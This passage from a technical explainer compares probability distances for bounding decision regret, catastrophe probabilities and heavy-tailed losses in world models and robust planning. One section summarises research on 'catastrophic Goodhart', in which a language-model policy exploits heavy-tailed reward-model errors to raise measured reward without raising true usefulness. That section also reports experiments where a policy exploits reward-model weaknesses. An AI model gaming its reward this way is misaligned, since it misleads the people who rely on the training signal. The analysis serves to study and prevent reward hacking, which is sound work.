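If flood damage rises with water level to at most $10 million and d_K is 0.01, the error in expected damage is at most $100,000. This margin is additive, so it is as weak for rare events as the margin from total variation.

Kolmogorov distance can miss a catastrophe that depends on two quantities together if it is computed for each one separately. Suppose each of two pumps fails in 1% of storms, and the model gets both rates right but treats the failures as independent. It predicts that both pumps fail in 0.01% of storms. In fact, they share a power supply and always fail together, so both fail in 1% of storms. The Kolmogorov distance is zero for each pump's output and 0.0099 for their combined output, so it reveals the error only if someone thinks to check the combined output.

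### Smooth functions from a kernel

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel k(x, y), which scores how similar two outcomes are. A common choice is a bell curve of width h:

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2h²))

Let X and X′ be independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from Q. Then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 · E[k(X, Y)]

If P and Q are the same, outcomes are on average as similar across the two distributions as within each one, so the terms cancel. Every term is an average, so a developer can estimate MMD from samples.

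MMD checks functions that are weighted sums of bell curves, f(x) = sum of w_i · k(x, z_i), or limits of such sums. The squared size of f is the sum of w_i · w_j · k(z_i, z_j) over all pairs, and F contains the functions of size at most 1. If a loss has size B, the error in its expected value is at most B · MMD. For example, the loss k(x, 30), a bell curve that peaks at 1 for a stopping distance of 30 metres, has size 1, so the error in its expected value is at most the MMD.

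A loss that jumps at a safety limit has no finite size, because all functions built from this kernel are smooth. The car in the previous section must stop within 30 m. The model predicts that it stops at 29.995 m, but it actually stops at 30.005 m. With a bell curve 1 m wide, MMD is only 0.01, even though the car always passes the limit and the model predicts that it never does.

Distant catastrophes also have little effect on this MMD. Moving one outcome in a thousand changes it by at most 0.0014, whether the outcome moves by 100 m or 10 km.

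With a poorly chosen kernel, MMD can miss even more. If k(x, y) = xy, MMD is the difference between the two means. If a model then predicts a guaranteed loss of $1,000 when the truth is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million, the distance is zero. If the kernel meets certain conditions, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. *Kernel Quantile Embeddings and Associated Probability Metrics* (2025) proposes kernel distances that have this property under weaker conditions.

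### The losses of the available actions

A developer can also take F directly from the decision. Let L_a be the loss from action a, as a function of the outcome, and define

d_A(P, Q) = the largest value of |E_P[L_a] − E_Q[L_a]| for any available action a

The regret from choosing the action that looks best under Q is then at most 2 · d_A, by the argument in the first section. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (Liu and Liu, 2026) traces metrics of this kind to stochastic programming, where researchers use them to study how errors in a distribution affect the solution of an optimisation problem.

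Matching the metric to the decision matters because the same distance can give very different guarantees for different decisions. Besbes and colleagues compare the pricing problem from the first section with two other textbook decisions. In one, a shop orders stock before it knows demand and pays for every unit too many or too few. In the other, a skier who doesn't know how long a trip will last decides when to stop renting skis and buy them. The table shows how the worst-case regret from optimising under the wrong distribution depends on the distance ε and on M, the largest possible outcome.

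| Decision | Kolmogorov distance ε | Wasserstein distance ε |
|---|---|---|
| Stocking a shop | Proportional to Mε | Proportional to ε |
| Setting a price | Proportional to Mε | Stays of order M, however small ε is |
| Renting or buying skis | Proportional to Mε | Does not shrink with ε |

The shop's cost changes gradually with demand, so a small Wasserstein error does little harm, but the skier's cost jumps if the trip lasts just long enough to trigger the purchase. If the skier knows the size of the error, ε, a strategy designed for an error of that size reduces worst-case regret to roughly ε when the error is measured in Kolmogorov distance and roughly √ε when it is measured in Wasserstein distance.

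Suppose the owner of a riverside campsite can move the caravans before a flood for $10,000. Leaving them costs nothing if the water stays at or below 3 m, and $1 million if it rises higher. The loss from moving them is constant, so d_A is $1 million times the error in the predicted probability that the water passes 3 m. Suppose also that the local hospital floods when the water rises above 8 m. If the model predicts 6 m and the water reaches 9 m, d_A is zero even though the model failed to predict that the hospital would flood.

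### Comparing the best actions

The campsite also shows how Wasserstein distance and regret can disagree.

| | Predicted 6 m, true 9 m | Predicted 2.99 m, true 3.01 m |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 3 m | 0.02 m |
| Best action according to the model | Move | Leave |
| Best action in truth | Move | Move |
| Regret from following the model | $0 | $990,000 |

Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making*, propose a distance that depends on the best achievable loss. Let H(P) be the lowest expected loss that any single action achieves under P, and let M now be the equal mixture of P and Q. One version of their H-divergence is

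H(M) − ½ · (H(P) + H(Q))

The extra loss from choosing one action for the whole mixture, instead of the best action for each half, can't be negative. It is zero exactly when some action is best under both distributions. If the actions are forecasts and the loss is log loss, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. Another choice of actions and loss gives squared MMD. Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to climate change by measuring the extra loss from using the same energy infrastructure for a whole period instead of adapting it.

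H-divergence is zero for the 6 m prediction. For the 2.99 m prediction it is $5,000, although following the model costs an extra $990,000. H-divergence is the regret of the best compromise action, averaged over P and Q. Here the compromise is to move the caravans, which has no regret under the true distribution and a regret of $10,000 under the model, but an owner who trusts the model leaves them in place. A small H-divergence means that a good compromise exists, but it doesn't limit the regret from following the model. If the model rates two actions as equally good, the divergence can be zero while one of them is disastrous.

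Liu and Liu measure the regret itself. They consider a population in which everyone has their own costs and receives the decision that is best for them. The costs then change but the decisions stay the same. They match members of the old population with members of the new one, choosing the matching with the lowest average regret. Their decision-focused divergence is a transport distance, like Wasserstein distance, with regret in place of physical distance.

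The true and predicted distributions each contain a single certain outcome, so there is only one way to match them, and the divergence is $0 for the 6 m prediction and $990,000 for the 2.99 m prediction. Swapping the truth and the 2.99 m prediction gives $10,000, the cost of moving the caravans unnecessarily. This asymmetry is useful because the two mistakes are not equally bad.

The divergence is a lower limit on regret, so it is better for showing that decisions need revising than for certifying that they are safe. Suppose half of a hospital's patients do best on drug A and half on drug B, both this year and next. The divergence is zero even if every patient switches groups and ends up on the wrong drug. No distance between the two populations could detect the switch, because the populations are identical. Liu also describes a pessimistic version that takes the matching with the highest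 average regret, which is safer when nobody can follow individuals over time.

Liu and Liu used data on patients with Parkinson's disease and adjusted the matching to reproduce the observed share of patients whose best decision had not changed. Their estimates of regret were closer to the regret they found by tracking patients than were estimates from Wasserstein matching or from treating the two populations as independent.

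### Every policy that might be chosen

Moving the caravans doesn't change how much the river rises. In many other problems, actions change what happens next, so each policy has its own true and predicted distributions of outcomes. A model trained on cautious drivers may predict their journeys well but fail for a policy that drives twice as fast. If an optimiser can choose either policy, the model has to be accurate for both.

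*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) ranks four requirements for a world model from strongest to weakest.

| What must be close | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The distribution of whole trajectories, for every policy | Protects every reward that depends on the trajectory, but is infeasible in large environments |
| The distribution of the next state, wherever relevant policies go | Easier to train for, but still counts details that do not affect the reward |
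| The value of every policy, meaning its expected total reward | Ignores details that do not affect the reward |
| The value of the best policy only | Too weak to choose a policy safely |

An example with two policies shows why the last requirement fails. Suppose policy A earns 10 and policy B earns 0, but the model predicts the reverse. The best value is 10 both in reality and according to the model, but policy B, which the model ranks first, earns 0.

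Dann and colleagues therefore aim for accurate values for all policies. Let V_P(π) and V_Q(π) be the true and predicted values of policy π. They look for the model Q that minimises

the largest value of |V_P(π) − V_Q(π)| for any policy π

They describe this as a game in which one player picks the model and an opponent picks the policy that exposes its largest error.

If this largest error is at most ε, the first section's argument about regret applies to policies too, so the policy rated best by the model is worth at most 2ε less than the truly best one. The shortfall can be that large. If one policy is worth 0 and another 2ε, a model can rate both at ε within the error limit, and the worse one may then be chosen. A shortfall arises only if the model overrates the chosen policy or underrates the best one, so overrating a policy that nobody chooses does no harm.

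### Searching for the model's worst errors

Checking every policy is impractical, so Dann and colleagues use a limit that involves only single steps. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted next states, averaged over the training data, and let K limit how fast the predicted value changes with the state. Then the largest error in value is at most

γ · K · κ · W

Here γ is the discount factor. For any policy, the discounted number of visits to a state-action pair, divided by that pair's share of the data, is at most the coverage constant κ. If some policy can reach a state that the data do not cover, κ is infinite and the guarantee fails.

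To improve coverage, a developer can train a policy whose reward is the model's one-step error. This policy goes where the model is least accurate, and the developer retrains the model on what it finds there. The largest error in value is provably at most γK times the total discounted error that the best such policy can collect.

They tested the method on five simulated machines, with initial training data that contained few examples of sensitive situations such as ground contact or joints at their limits. The baseline was a model fitted only to those initial data. The table shows the baseline's prediction error, then the new method's, each averaged over five runs.

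| Task | Error overall | Error in sensitive situations |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 → 0.076 | 0.178 → 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 → 0.080 | 0.154 → 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 → 0.068 | 0.140 → 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 → 0.184 | 0.383 → 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 → 0.134 | 0.235 → 0.135 |

Errors in sensitive situations fell by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20, although the pendulum model got worse overall. The new method also collected extra data from the difficult regions, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the new objective and how much from better data.

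In another experiment, both methods collected a million steps of data. The baseline used a policy optimized for high reward to collect its data, and fitted its model by maximum likelihood. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each learned model. Policies trained in the new method's model performed close to the best possible level in all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's model failed in three. The "real" environment in these tests was a physics simulator.

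Two features of the method limit its use for preventing catastrophes. It learns about errors by visiting the places where they are largest, which would be unacceptable if those places included a reactor meltdown. It also measures single steps by Wasserstein distance, which brings back some of the detail that the focus on accurate policy values was meant to exclude. Dann and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification can be overly conservative.

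### Catastrophes that are not on the list

One objection to narrow distances is that they miss catastrophes nobody listed, such as the flooded hospital. The 2ε guarantee likewise covers only the policies that the developer included. If nobody can list every harm in advance, a distance that checks everything seems safer.

Dann and colleagues reply that matching everything is infeasible and wastes a model's limited capacity. Their example is an environment with a television showing static in the background. Suppose the screen has 1,000 pixels, each black or white at random, and a model gives every pixel a 60% chance of being black. Its KL divergence is about 20 nats per image, compared with 0.0059 nats for the earlier drone model that understated the crash rate a thousandfold. Correcting the static would therefore reduce log loss about 3,500 times as much as correcting the crash rate.

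Broad coverage is also less useful when the catastrophe is rare. A total variation distance of 0.01 limits the error in the predicted probability of any event, including one involving the hospital, to one percentage point. A prediction could therefore assign zero probability to a catastrophe whose true probability is 0.5%.

But the reply does not make the list complete, because someone has to decide that the screen is irrelevant. If the screen is actually an alarm panel and the reward does not depend on alarms, the model can predict every policy's value exactly and still predict the alarms badly.

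A distance that compares only total expected cost can miss an error in the probability of a catastrophe, even if the total includes the catastrophe's cost. Suppose a late parcel costs $100 and a drone crash costs $10,000, with true probabilities of 9.9% and 0.1% per flight. The expected cost is $19.90 per flight. A model that predicts delays on 19.89% of flights and crashes on one in a million also gives an expected cost of $19.90.

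A developer should therefore check each named catastrophe as a separate yes-or-no loss, for every policy the system could choose. The limit on its probability can then be multiplicative, without requiring the same accuracy about minor losses such as late parcels. A second check, using a broad distance with a looser margin, can also help protect against common harms that nobody listed, but both checks can miss an unlisted catastrophe whose probability is below that margin.

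## The worst expected loss a given distance allows

A planner who knows that a model is imperfect can prepare for the worst distribution that is still close to it. The ambiguity set contains every distribution P within a chosen distance, the radius, of the prediction Q. Robust planning picks the action a that minimises

the largest value of E_P[L_a] for any P in the ambiguity set

If the true distribution is in the set, the true expected loss of the chosen action is at most this value.

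Suppose one delivery route has a guaranteed loss of 10, and a model predicts that another has a 0.9% chance of a loss of 1,000 and otherwise no loss. The second route looks better because its predicted expected loss is 9. But if the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions could be as high as 0.01, the true chance of the large loss could be 1.9%, and the expected loss 19. A robust planner therefore takes the first route.

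### One heavy-tailed loss under five distances

The choice of distance matters most when losses have no upper limit. Suppose the model predicts a Pareto distribution, which insurers often use for large claims:

Q(L > x) = 1/x³ for x of at least 1

The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75. One loss in a thousand exceeds 10, and one in a billion exceeds 1,000.

| Limit on the distance | Largest expected loss | For the Pareto loss |
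|---|---|---|
| TV ≤ ε | Take ε of probability from the smallest losses and put it on the largest possible loss | Infinite for any ε above 0 |
| KL(P‖Q) ≤ δ | Least value, for any λ above 0, of λδ + λ ln E_Q[e^(L/λ)] | Infinite for any δ above 0 |
| χ² ≤ ρ | At most E_Q[L] + √(ρ · variance of L under Q) | 1.59 for ρ = 0.01 |
| P/Q ≤ c | CVaR under Q, for the worst 1/c of cases | 1.89 for c = 2 |
| W ≤ r | At most E_Q[L] + K · r, where K is the Lipschitz constant of L | 1.51 for r = 0.01 |

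The radii are in different units, so the finite values cannot be used to rank the distances. The infinite values are more informative because they stay infinite no matter how small the radius is.

A total variation distance of 0.01 allows 1% of the probability to move to an outcome with loss M. This adds about M/100 to the expected loss, and M can be arbitrarily large.

The KL formula comes from the inequality E_P[g] ≤ ln E_Q[e^g] + KL(P‖Q), which appeared in the section on rare events. Setting g = L/λ and multiplying by λ gives an upper limit on expected loss for each λ, and the lowest of these limits is the worst expected loss that the KL divergence allows. If the model predicts exponentially distributed losses with a mean of 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows an expected loss of at most 1.15. For the Pareto loss, e^(L/λ) grows faster than any power of L, so its average under Q is infinite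 for every λ, and so is the limit.

For chi-squared, let μ be the mean of L under Q. Since P and Q both add up to 1,

E_P[L] − E_Q[L] = sum of (P − Q)/√Q · √Q(L − μ)

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to √χ² times the standard deviation of L. The Pareto loss reaches the limit when P/Q rises in a straight line with the loss, as 1 + 0.115(L − 1.5). This worst distribution has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

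With a likelihood-ratio bound of 2, the worst distribution doubles the probability of every outcome in the worst half and gives the rest zero probability. The median Pareto loss is 1.26, and the worst expected loss is the average above that median, 1.89. In general, the worst expected loss under a bound of c is 1.5 times the cube root of c, so even a bound of 1,000 allows an expected loss of only 15.

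The Wasserstein figure measures the distance between two outcomes as the difference in their losses, so K is 1. Adding 0.01 to every loss reaches the limit, as does adding 10,000 to one loss in a million.

Rényi divergence lies between KL divergence and the likelihood-ratio bound. Hölder's inequality gives

E_P[L] ≤ exp((α − 1)/α · D_α(P‖Q)) · (E_Q[L^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

For the Pareto loss, the average of L^k is finite only when k is below 3, so the bound is finite only for orders above 1.5. At orders of 1.5 or less, the expected loss can again be infinite at every radius.

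### Moving a little probability far into the tail

The value for KL divergence is infinite because a distribution P can be close to the Pareto model but much worse. We can construct such a P by raising the probability of exceeding a large threshold t from 1/t³ to 10/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of t the same. The average Pareto loss above t is 1.5t, so the raised tail adds about 15 to the expected loss, whatever t is.

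| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under P | KL(P‖Q), in nats | Expected loss under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 16.5 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 0.00029 | 16.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.000001% | 0.00000043 | 16.5 |

The divergence shrinks towards zero while the expected loss stays at eleven times the prediction. Raising the tail to 1,000/t instead gives an expected loss of about 1,500, and when t is 1 billion, the KL divergence is still only 0.00005 nats.

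The construction works because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio P/Q. That logarithm grows only as ln t when the predicted distribution Q has a Pareto tail, while the loss grows as t. With an exponential tail, −ln Q grows as fast as t, so the KL divergence grows as fast as the added loss and the expected loss stays finite.

Capping the loss makes the worst-case expected loss finite under both total variation and KL divergence, but the result depends heavily on the cap. If no loss can exceed 1 million, a total variation of 0.01 allows an expected loss of about 10,000, and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows about 310. With a cap of 1 billion, the same KL divergence allows about 190,000. Without a cap, a robust planner who uses either distance assigns an infinite worst case to every action with a Pareto loss, and so cannot choose between those actions.

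### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this result for language-model training with a reward and a penalty on KL(π‖π₀), the divergence of the new policy from the base policy. π₀ takes the place of Q, and the reward that of the loss. The measured reward U is the true usefulness V plus an error X, which arises because the reward model has learned from limited and biased human judgements.

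They use the construction above to prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target M and any limit ε there is a policy with an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. The proof also applies to language models, because a policy that writes one token at a time can produce any distribution over finished texts, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

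If true usefulness, V, is light-tailed, its average cannot move far when KL divergence is small. The measured reward can then grow without bound while average V stays about the same as under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

If X and V are instead independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average of V under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward errors violate independence, and this matters even when tails are light. In one of their examples, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from errors on middling outputs, so selecting for such scores never raises the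 average of V much above 1.

These theorems show that harmful policies exist within the KL budget, but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely increase together, and usefulness might increase too. They think training is more likely to find a harmful policy when developers hold KL divergence at a fixed target.

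They also measured the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. A language model can write only finitely many texts of a given length, so its rewards have a maximum, and they count a tail as heavy in practice if the rewards get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were heavy-tailed.

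Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched directly for texts with high rewards. The best text scored about 1.9 above the average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They therefore found no sign of the problem in these reward models. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and later reward models may have heavier tails.

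### Replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence in training

If the weakness lies in KL divergence, a divergence that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily should help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares KL with Rényi divergence. Under a KL limit, the best policy multiplies each text's base probability by an exponential function of its reward. Under a Rényi limit of order α, it multiplies by (reward − threshold)^(1/(α−1)) and gives texts below the threshold no probability. At order 2, the multiplier grows only linearly with reward above the threshold.

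A Rényi budget provably limits the gain in average reward when the probability that a reward differs from its average by more than t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/C)^θ), up to a constant factor. This condition allows heavy tails with θ below 1, but not Pareto tails, which need the condition on the order given earlier. The limit is loose for small budgets because it is at least 2C even when the two policies are identical. It applies to the measured reward, so it rules out runaway scores but doesn't guarantee good outputs.

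Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. A stronger reward model that was not used in training scored the resulting outputs. To make the training reward heavy-tailed, they raised its absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of the outputs, but at the 8th power a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

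With a KL penalty and these transformed rewards, the stronger model's scores first rose as the policy moved away from the base model, then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, those scores typically rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the reward gave the same pattern, as did a further experiment in which the policy learned to exploit weaknesses in a reward model, which produced a heavy tail without any transformation.

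The comparison favours Rényi divergence, but its treatment of tails may not explain all of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues multiplied every penalty by the same coefficient, 1, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence. The Rényi runs therefore penalised the same change in policy more heavily. A KL run with a larger coefficient might also have avoided the collapse.

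### How heavy a tail each distance admits

Engineers face a related problem when they have, for example, 200 years of wind records for New York and need the wind speed that a skyscraper will meet only once in 1,000 years. They fit a distribution to the observed extremes and extrapolate. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, ask how wrong the extrapolation could be if the true distribution is only close to the fitted one.

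For a Rényi divergence of order α above 1, they prove that the tail exponent can fall to (α − 1)/α times the model's, whatever the radius. The Pareto loss has an exponent of 3, which can fall to 2.7 at order 10, 1.5 at order 2, and 1 at order 1.5, where the mean becomes infinite. If the model's tail is exponential, the worst tail within a Rényi ball still falls faster than any power of x.

KL divergence allows much heavier tails. Every KL ball around a Pareto model contains a distribution whose chance of exceeding x shrinks only in proportion to 1/(ln x)³. At x = 10¹⁰⁰, that expression is about one in 12 million, while the Pareto model gives a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. Blanchet and Murthy call such worst cases "neither useful nor interesting".

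*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) extends the analysis to Wasserstein distance and many f-divergences. The table applies these results to the Pareto loss and adds total variation and the likelihood-ratio bound, which are simple to work out.

| Distributions allowed | Highest probability of a loss above 1,000 | How this limit falls for a large threshold x |
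|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 1 in a billion | As 1/x³ |
| Likelihood ratio at most 2 | 2 in a billion | As 1/x³ |
| Chi-squared at most 0.01 | 3 in a million | As 1/x^1.5 |
| Wasserstein at most 0.01 | 11 in a million | As 1/x |
| KL at most 0.01 nats | 800 in a million | As 1/ln x |
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 1% | It stays at about 1% |

The Wasserstein limit falls as 1/x whatever tail the model has, so a careful fit to the extremes does not improve it. A different distribution in the set reaches the limit at each threshold. No single distribution reaches it at all of them, because a tail that fell as 1/x would have an infinite mean, and the expected loss is limited to 1.51.

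Birghila and colleagues make the Wasserstein limit fall faster by measuring the distance between two losses as the difference between their s-th powers. The worst-case probability of a loss above x then falls as 1/x^s. However, s must be below the model's tail exponent, and they found no way to choose it from data.

### Giving extreme outcomes more weight

Total variation fails for unlimited losses because it charges the same for moving probability to a loss of 2 as to a loss of 2 million. Weighted total variation multiplies each error by a weight w(x) of at least 1:

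TV_w(P, Q) = sum over x of w(x) · |P(x) − Q(x)|

With all weights equal to 1, this is twice the ordinary total variation. If the size of the loss never exceeds k times the weight, then

|E_P[L] − E_Q[L]| ≤ sum of |L| · |P − Q| ≤ k · TV_w(P, Q)

For the Pareto loss, the loss itself can be the weight. A weighted total variation of 0.01 then keeps the expected loss at or below 1.51. The distribution with a raised tail, which had almost no KL divergence, has a weighted total variation of about 15.

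Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*, use this distance for repeated decisions. The usual guarantees limit the largest gap in value over all starting states. If the cost grows with the square of a machine's distance from its target, the gap between two policies can grow the same way, so these guarantees are infinite. Bozkurt and colleagues divide the gap at each state by that state's weight, which gives a finite guarantee that is looser for more extreme starting states.

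The guarantee requires that, from any state, the expected weight one step later be at most κ times the current weight, with γκ below 1, where γ is the discount factor. This stability condition allows states to become more extreme on average, but only more slowly than discounting reduces their importance. Earlier work generally required every policy to meet it, while Bozkurt and colleagues require it only of a few, including the best policies of the true and approximate models.

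Weights can help even when costs have an upper limit. In one of their examples, a shop's stock can range from −500 to 500, where a negative number means unfilled orders. True demand averages 4 units a day, and the model predicts 5. Under the policy that is best for the model, the stock soon settles between −8 and 2. A weight that grows with the cost gives a much tighter guarantee in this range than equal weights, because with equal weights, errors at extreme stock levels loosen the guarantee everywhere.

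With the weights, a developer still has to know the tail. To confirm that the weighted total variation is 0.01 for the Pareto loss, they have to know how much losses in the millions contribute to the average, which is the quantity in doubt.

### Choosing the radius

A robust guarantee applies only if the true distribution lies within the chosen radius. Birghila and colleagues estimate the radius from the distance between a fitted model and the data. They used 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from 1980 to 1990, each over a million kroner, and fitted a tail exponent of 2.03 to the largest 5%. For a Wasserstein distance with s = 1.5, they estimated a radius of 3.2.

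They also used a divergence closely related to Rényi divergence. Following Blanchet and Murthy, they chose its order so that the heaviest tail allowed matched the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval for the fitted tail. This gave an order of 2.86, a worst-case exponent of about 1.3 and an estimated radius of 0.01. Both worst-case tails were only slightly heavier than the heaviest tail in the confidence interval.

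Another approach is to make the set large enough to contain the truth with a stated probability. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the observed sample, allow a Wasserstein movement of ε, and then allow a KL divergence of η for sampling error. The chance that the set misses the truth is at most

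e^(−ηn) · (4/r)^m

Here n is the sample size, r is a resolution that depends on ε, and m is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover all possible outcomes. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, then r = 0.05 and m = 10, so an η of about 0.005 gives 99% confidence. The result requires outcomes to be bounded, so it does not apply to the Pareto loss.

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent set the radius using a detection-error probability, which is how often a statistician with the available data would fail to tell the model from the worst distribution in the set. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the best test errs with probability ½ − ½ · TV, where TV is measured between the distributions of whole samples. Suppose a planner has 100 years of river levels with a standard deviation of one metre, and wants to guard against any shift in the centre for which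 the best test would err at least 10% of the time. The largest such shift is 26 cm, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.033 nats.

This rule is reasonable for shifts of the whole distribution, but it gives little protection against errors far in the tail. For example, the Pareto model has an expected loss of 1.5, while the distribution that raises the chance of a loss above 1 million to one in 100,000 has an expected loss of 16.5. With 1,000 observations, the best test for telling them apart is still wrong 49.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A set that contains every distribution we cannot rule out from the data therefore has an infinite worst-case expected loss, unless we make an assumption about the tail or cap the loss.

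### Whether rare extremes should decide

Economists disagree about whether expected loss gives rare extremes too little weight or too much. Graciela Chichilnisky has argued since 2000 that standard expected-utility theory neglects them because of an axiom called monotone continuity. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one action to another still prefers it after a small enough chance of a given disaster is added to it. In Kenneth Arrow's example, a person who prefers a cent to nothing should also accept the cent with some small enough risk of death.

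For bounded losses, the insensitivity to rare events that Chichilnisky objects to follows from the total variation inequality. If losses lie between 0 and B, changing an action's outcomes on an event of probability ε changes its expected loss by at most εB. If one action's expected loss is lower than another's by g, changing both actions' outcomes on an event with probability below g/(2B) cannot reverse their ranking. With a maximum loss of 1 million and a gap of 1, this holds for every event rarer than one in two million.

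Chichilnisky would replace the axiom with one that requires sensitivity to rare events. The resulting rule adds to expected utility a term that responds to extreme outcomes however improbable they are. A defender of expected utility can reply that "neglect" is too strong a word. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1 million already counts as much as a certain loss of 1, and it fails to change a decision only when the other differences between the options outweigh that loss. The added term is also unattractive because a catastrophe can become a billion times less likely without losing any of its influence through that term.

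Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, published in 2009, raises the opposite difficulty. Weitzman considered future consumption under climate change when the spread of possible growth rates is unknown. If the logarithm of consumption is normal with a known variance, expected utility is finite. If the variance has to be estimated from finite data, the predicted distribution of the logarithm is a Student t, whose tail falls only as a power. Suppose the loss from consuming C is 1/C, which is the exponential of minus the logarithm of C. The exponential grows faster than the tail shrinks, so the average loss is infinite, for the same reason that the KL formula gave infinity for the Pareto loss. More data make the tail thinner, but the average stays infinite for any finite amount of data. The theorem itself concerns the value of passing a little consumption on to the future, which grows without limit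 in the same way.

The two arguments are compatible because Chichilnisky assumes bounded utility, while Weitzman lets utility fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. William Nordhaus objected that the dismal theorem holds only under special conditions, and that its assumption about utility is implausible. That assumption implies that society would give up almost everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of zero consumption, yet people accept small risks of death every day. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids and pandemics, and no society can spend without limit on each.

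Bounding utility removes the infinity, but Weitzman argued that the conclusion then depends on the bound, about which there is little evidence. The capped Pareto loss supports his argument, since its worst case under a KL limit depended heavily on the cap. Bounds can also distort decisions. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but a trading system with such a reward has no reason to avoid losses beyond the bound.

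A planner can avoid assigning a numerical loss to the worst outcome by limiting the probability of a catastrophe and minimising expected loss over the remaining outcomes. Choosing the limit still requires the planner to judge how bad the catastrophe would be.

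## Errors that build up over time and errors that are discounted

A limit on the probability of catastrophe usually has to cover a whole course of action, but most world models predict one step at a time. To predict further ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the next starting point, so every step adds a new error. How fast the total error grows depends on the distance used to measure it.

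### How each distance grows

The probability of a sequence is the product of its one-step probabilities, so the logarithm of P/Q for the sequence is a sum of one-step logarithms. Averaging under P gives an exact rule:

KL(P‖Q) over n steps = sum over t of the average KL divergence at step t

The divergence at each step is an average over the histories that really occur, so 0.01 nats per step adds up to 1 nat over 100 steps.

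For total variation, imagine running reality and the simulator side by side. If TV is at most ε at each step, whatever has happened before, an optimal coupling keeps two runs that have agreed so far in agreement for another step with probability at least 1 − ε. They agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so

TV over n steps ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≤ nε

The limit grows almost linearly at first and never exceeds 1.

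Wasserstein error can grow much faster, because the dynamics can amplify an existing gap. Suppose the predicted next state is within a Wasserstein distance Δ of the true one from every starting state, and that one step multiplies the distance between two distributions by at most K. The gap after n steps is then at most the amplified old gap plus the new error:

W_n ≤ K · W_(n−1) + Δ

So W_n is at most Δ · (1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1)). Asadi and colleagues prove this for any fixed sequence of actions. K can be the constant of the model or of reality, whichever is smaller, because the proof can use either one to bound how much each step multiplies the earlier error. For deterministic linear systems, no smaller bound is possible.

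The table shows the largest total that each distance allows when the one-step limit holds after every history.

| Distance | 1 step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, or Rényi divergence of any order above 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.99996 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.99 |
| Likelihood-ratio bound | 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 |
| Wasserstein, K = 0.9 | 0.01 m | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
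| Wasserstein, K = 1 | 0.01 m | 1 m | 10 m |
| Wasserstein, K = 1.1 | 0.01 m | 1,378 m | 2.5 × 10⁴⁰ m |

The last figure is larger than the observable universe. In a real system, the error stops growing when it reaches the width of the region the system can occupy, but by then the prediction is useless.

A developer who trains on log loss but needs a limit on total variation (TV) should add up the KL divergences across steps before converting the sum to a TV limit. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.0001 nats per step for 100 steps. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each step limits TV to 0.0071 per step, which allows up to 0.51 over the whole sequence. Adding first gives 0.01 nats, and applying the inequality to that sum limits TV over the whole sequence to 0.071.

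### The simulation lemma

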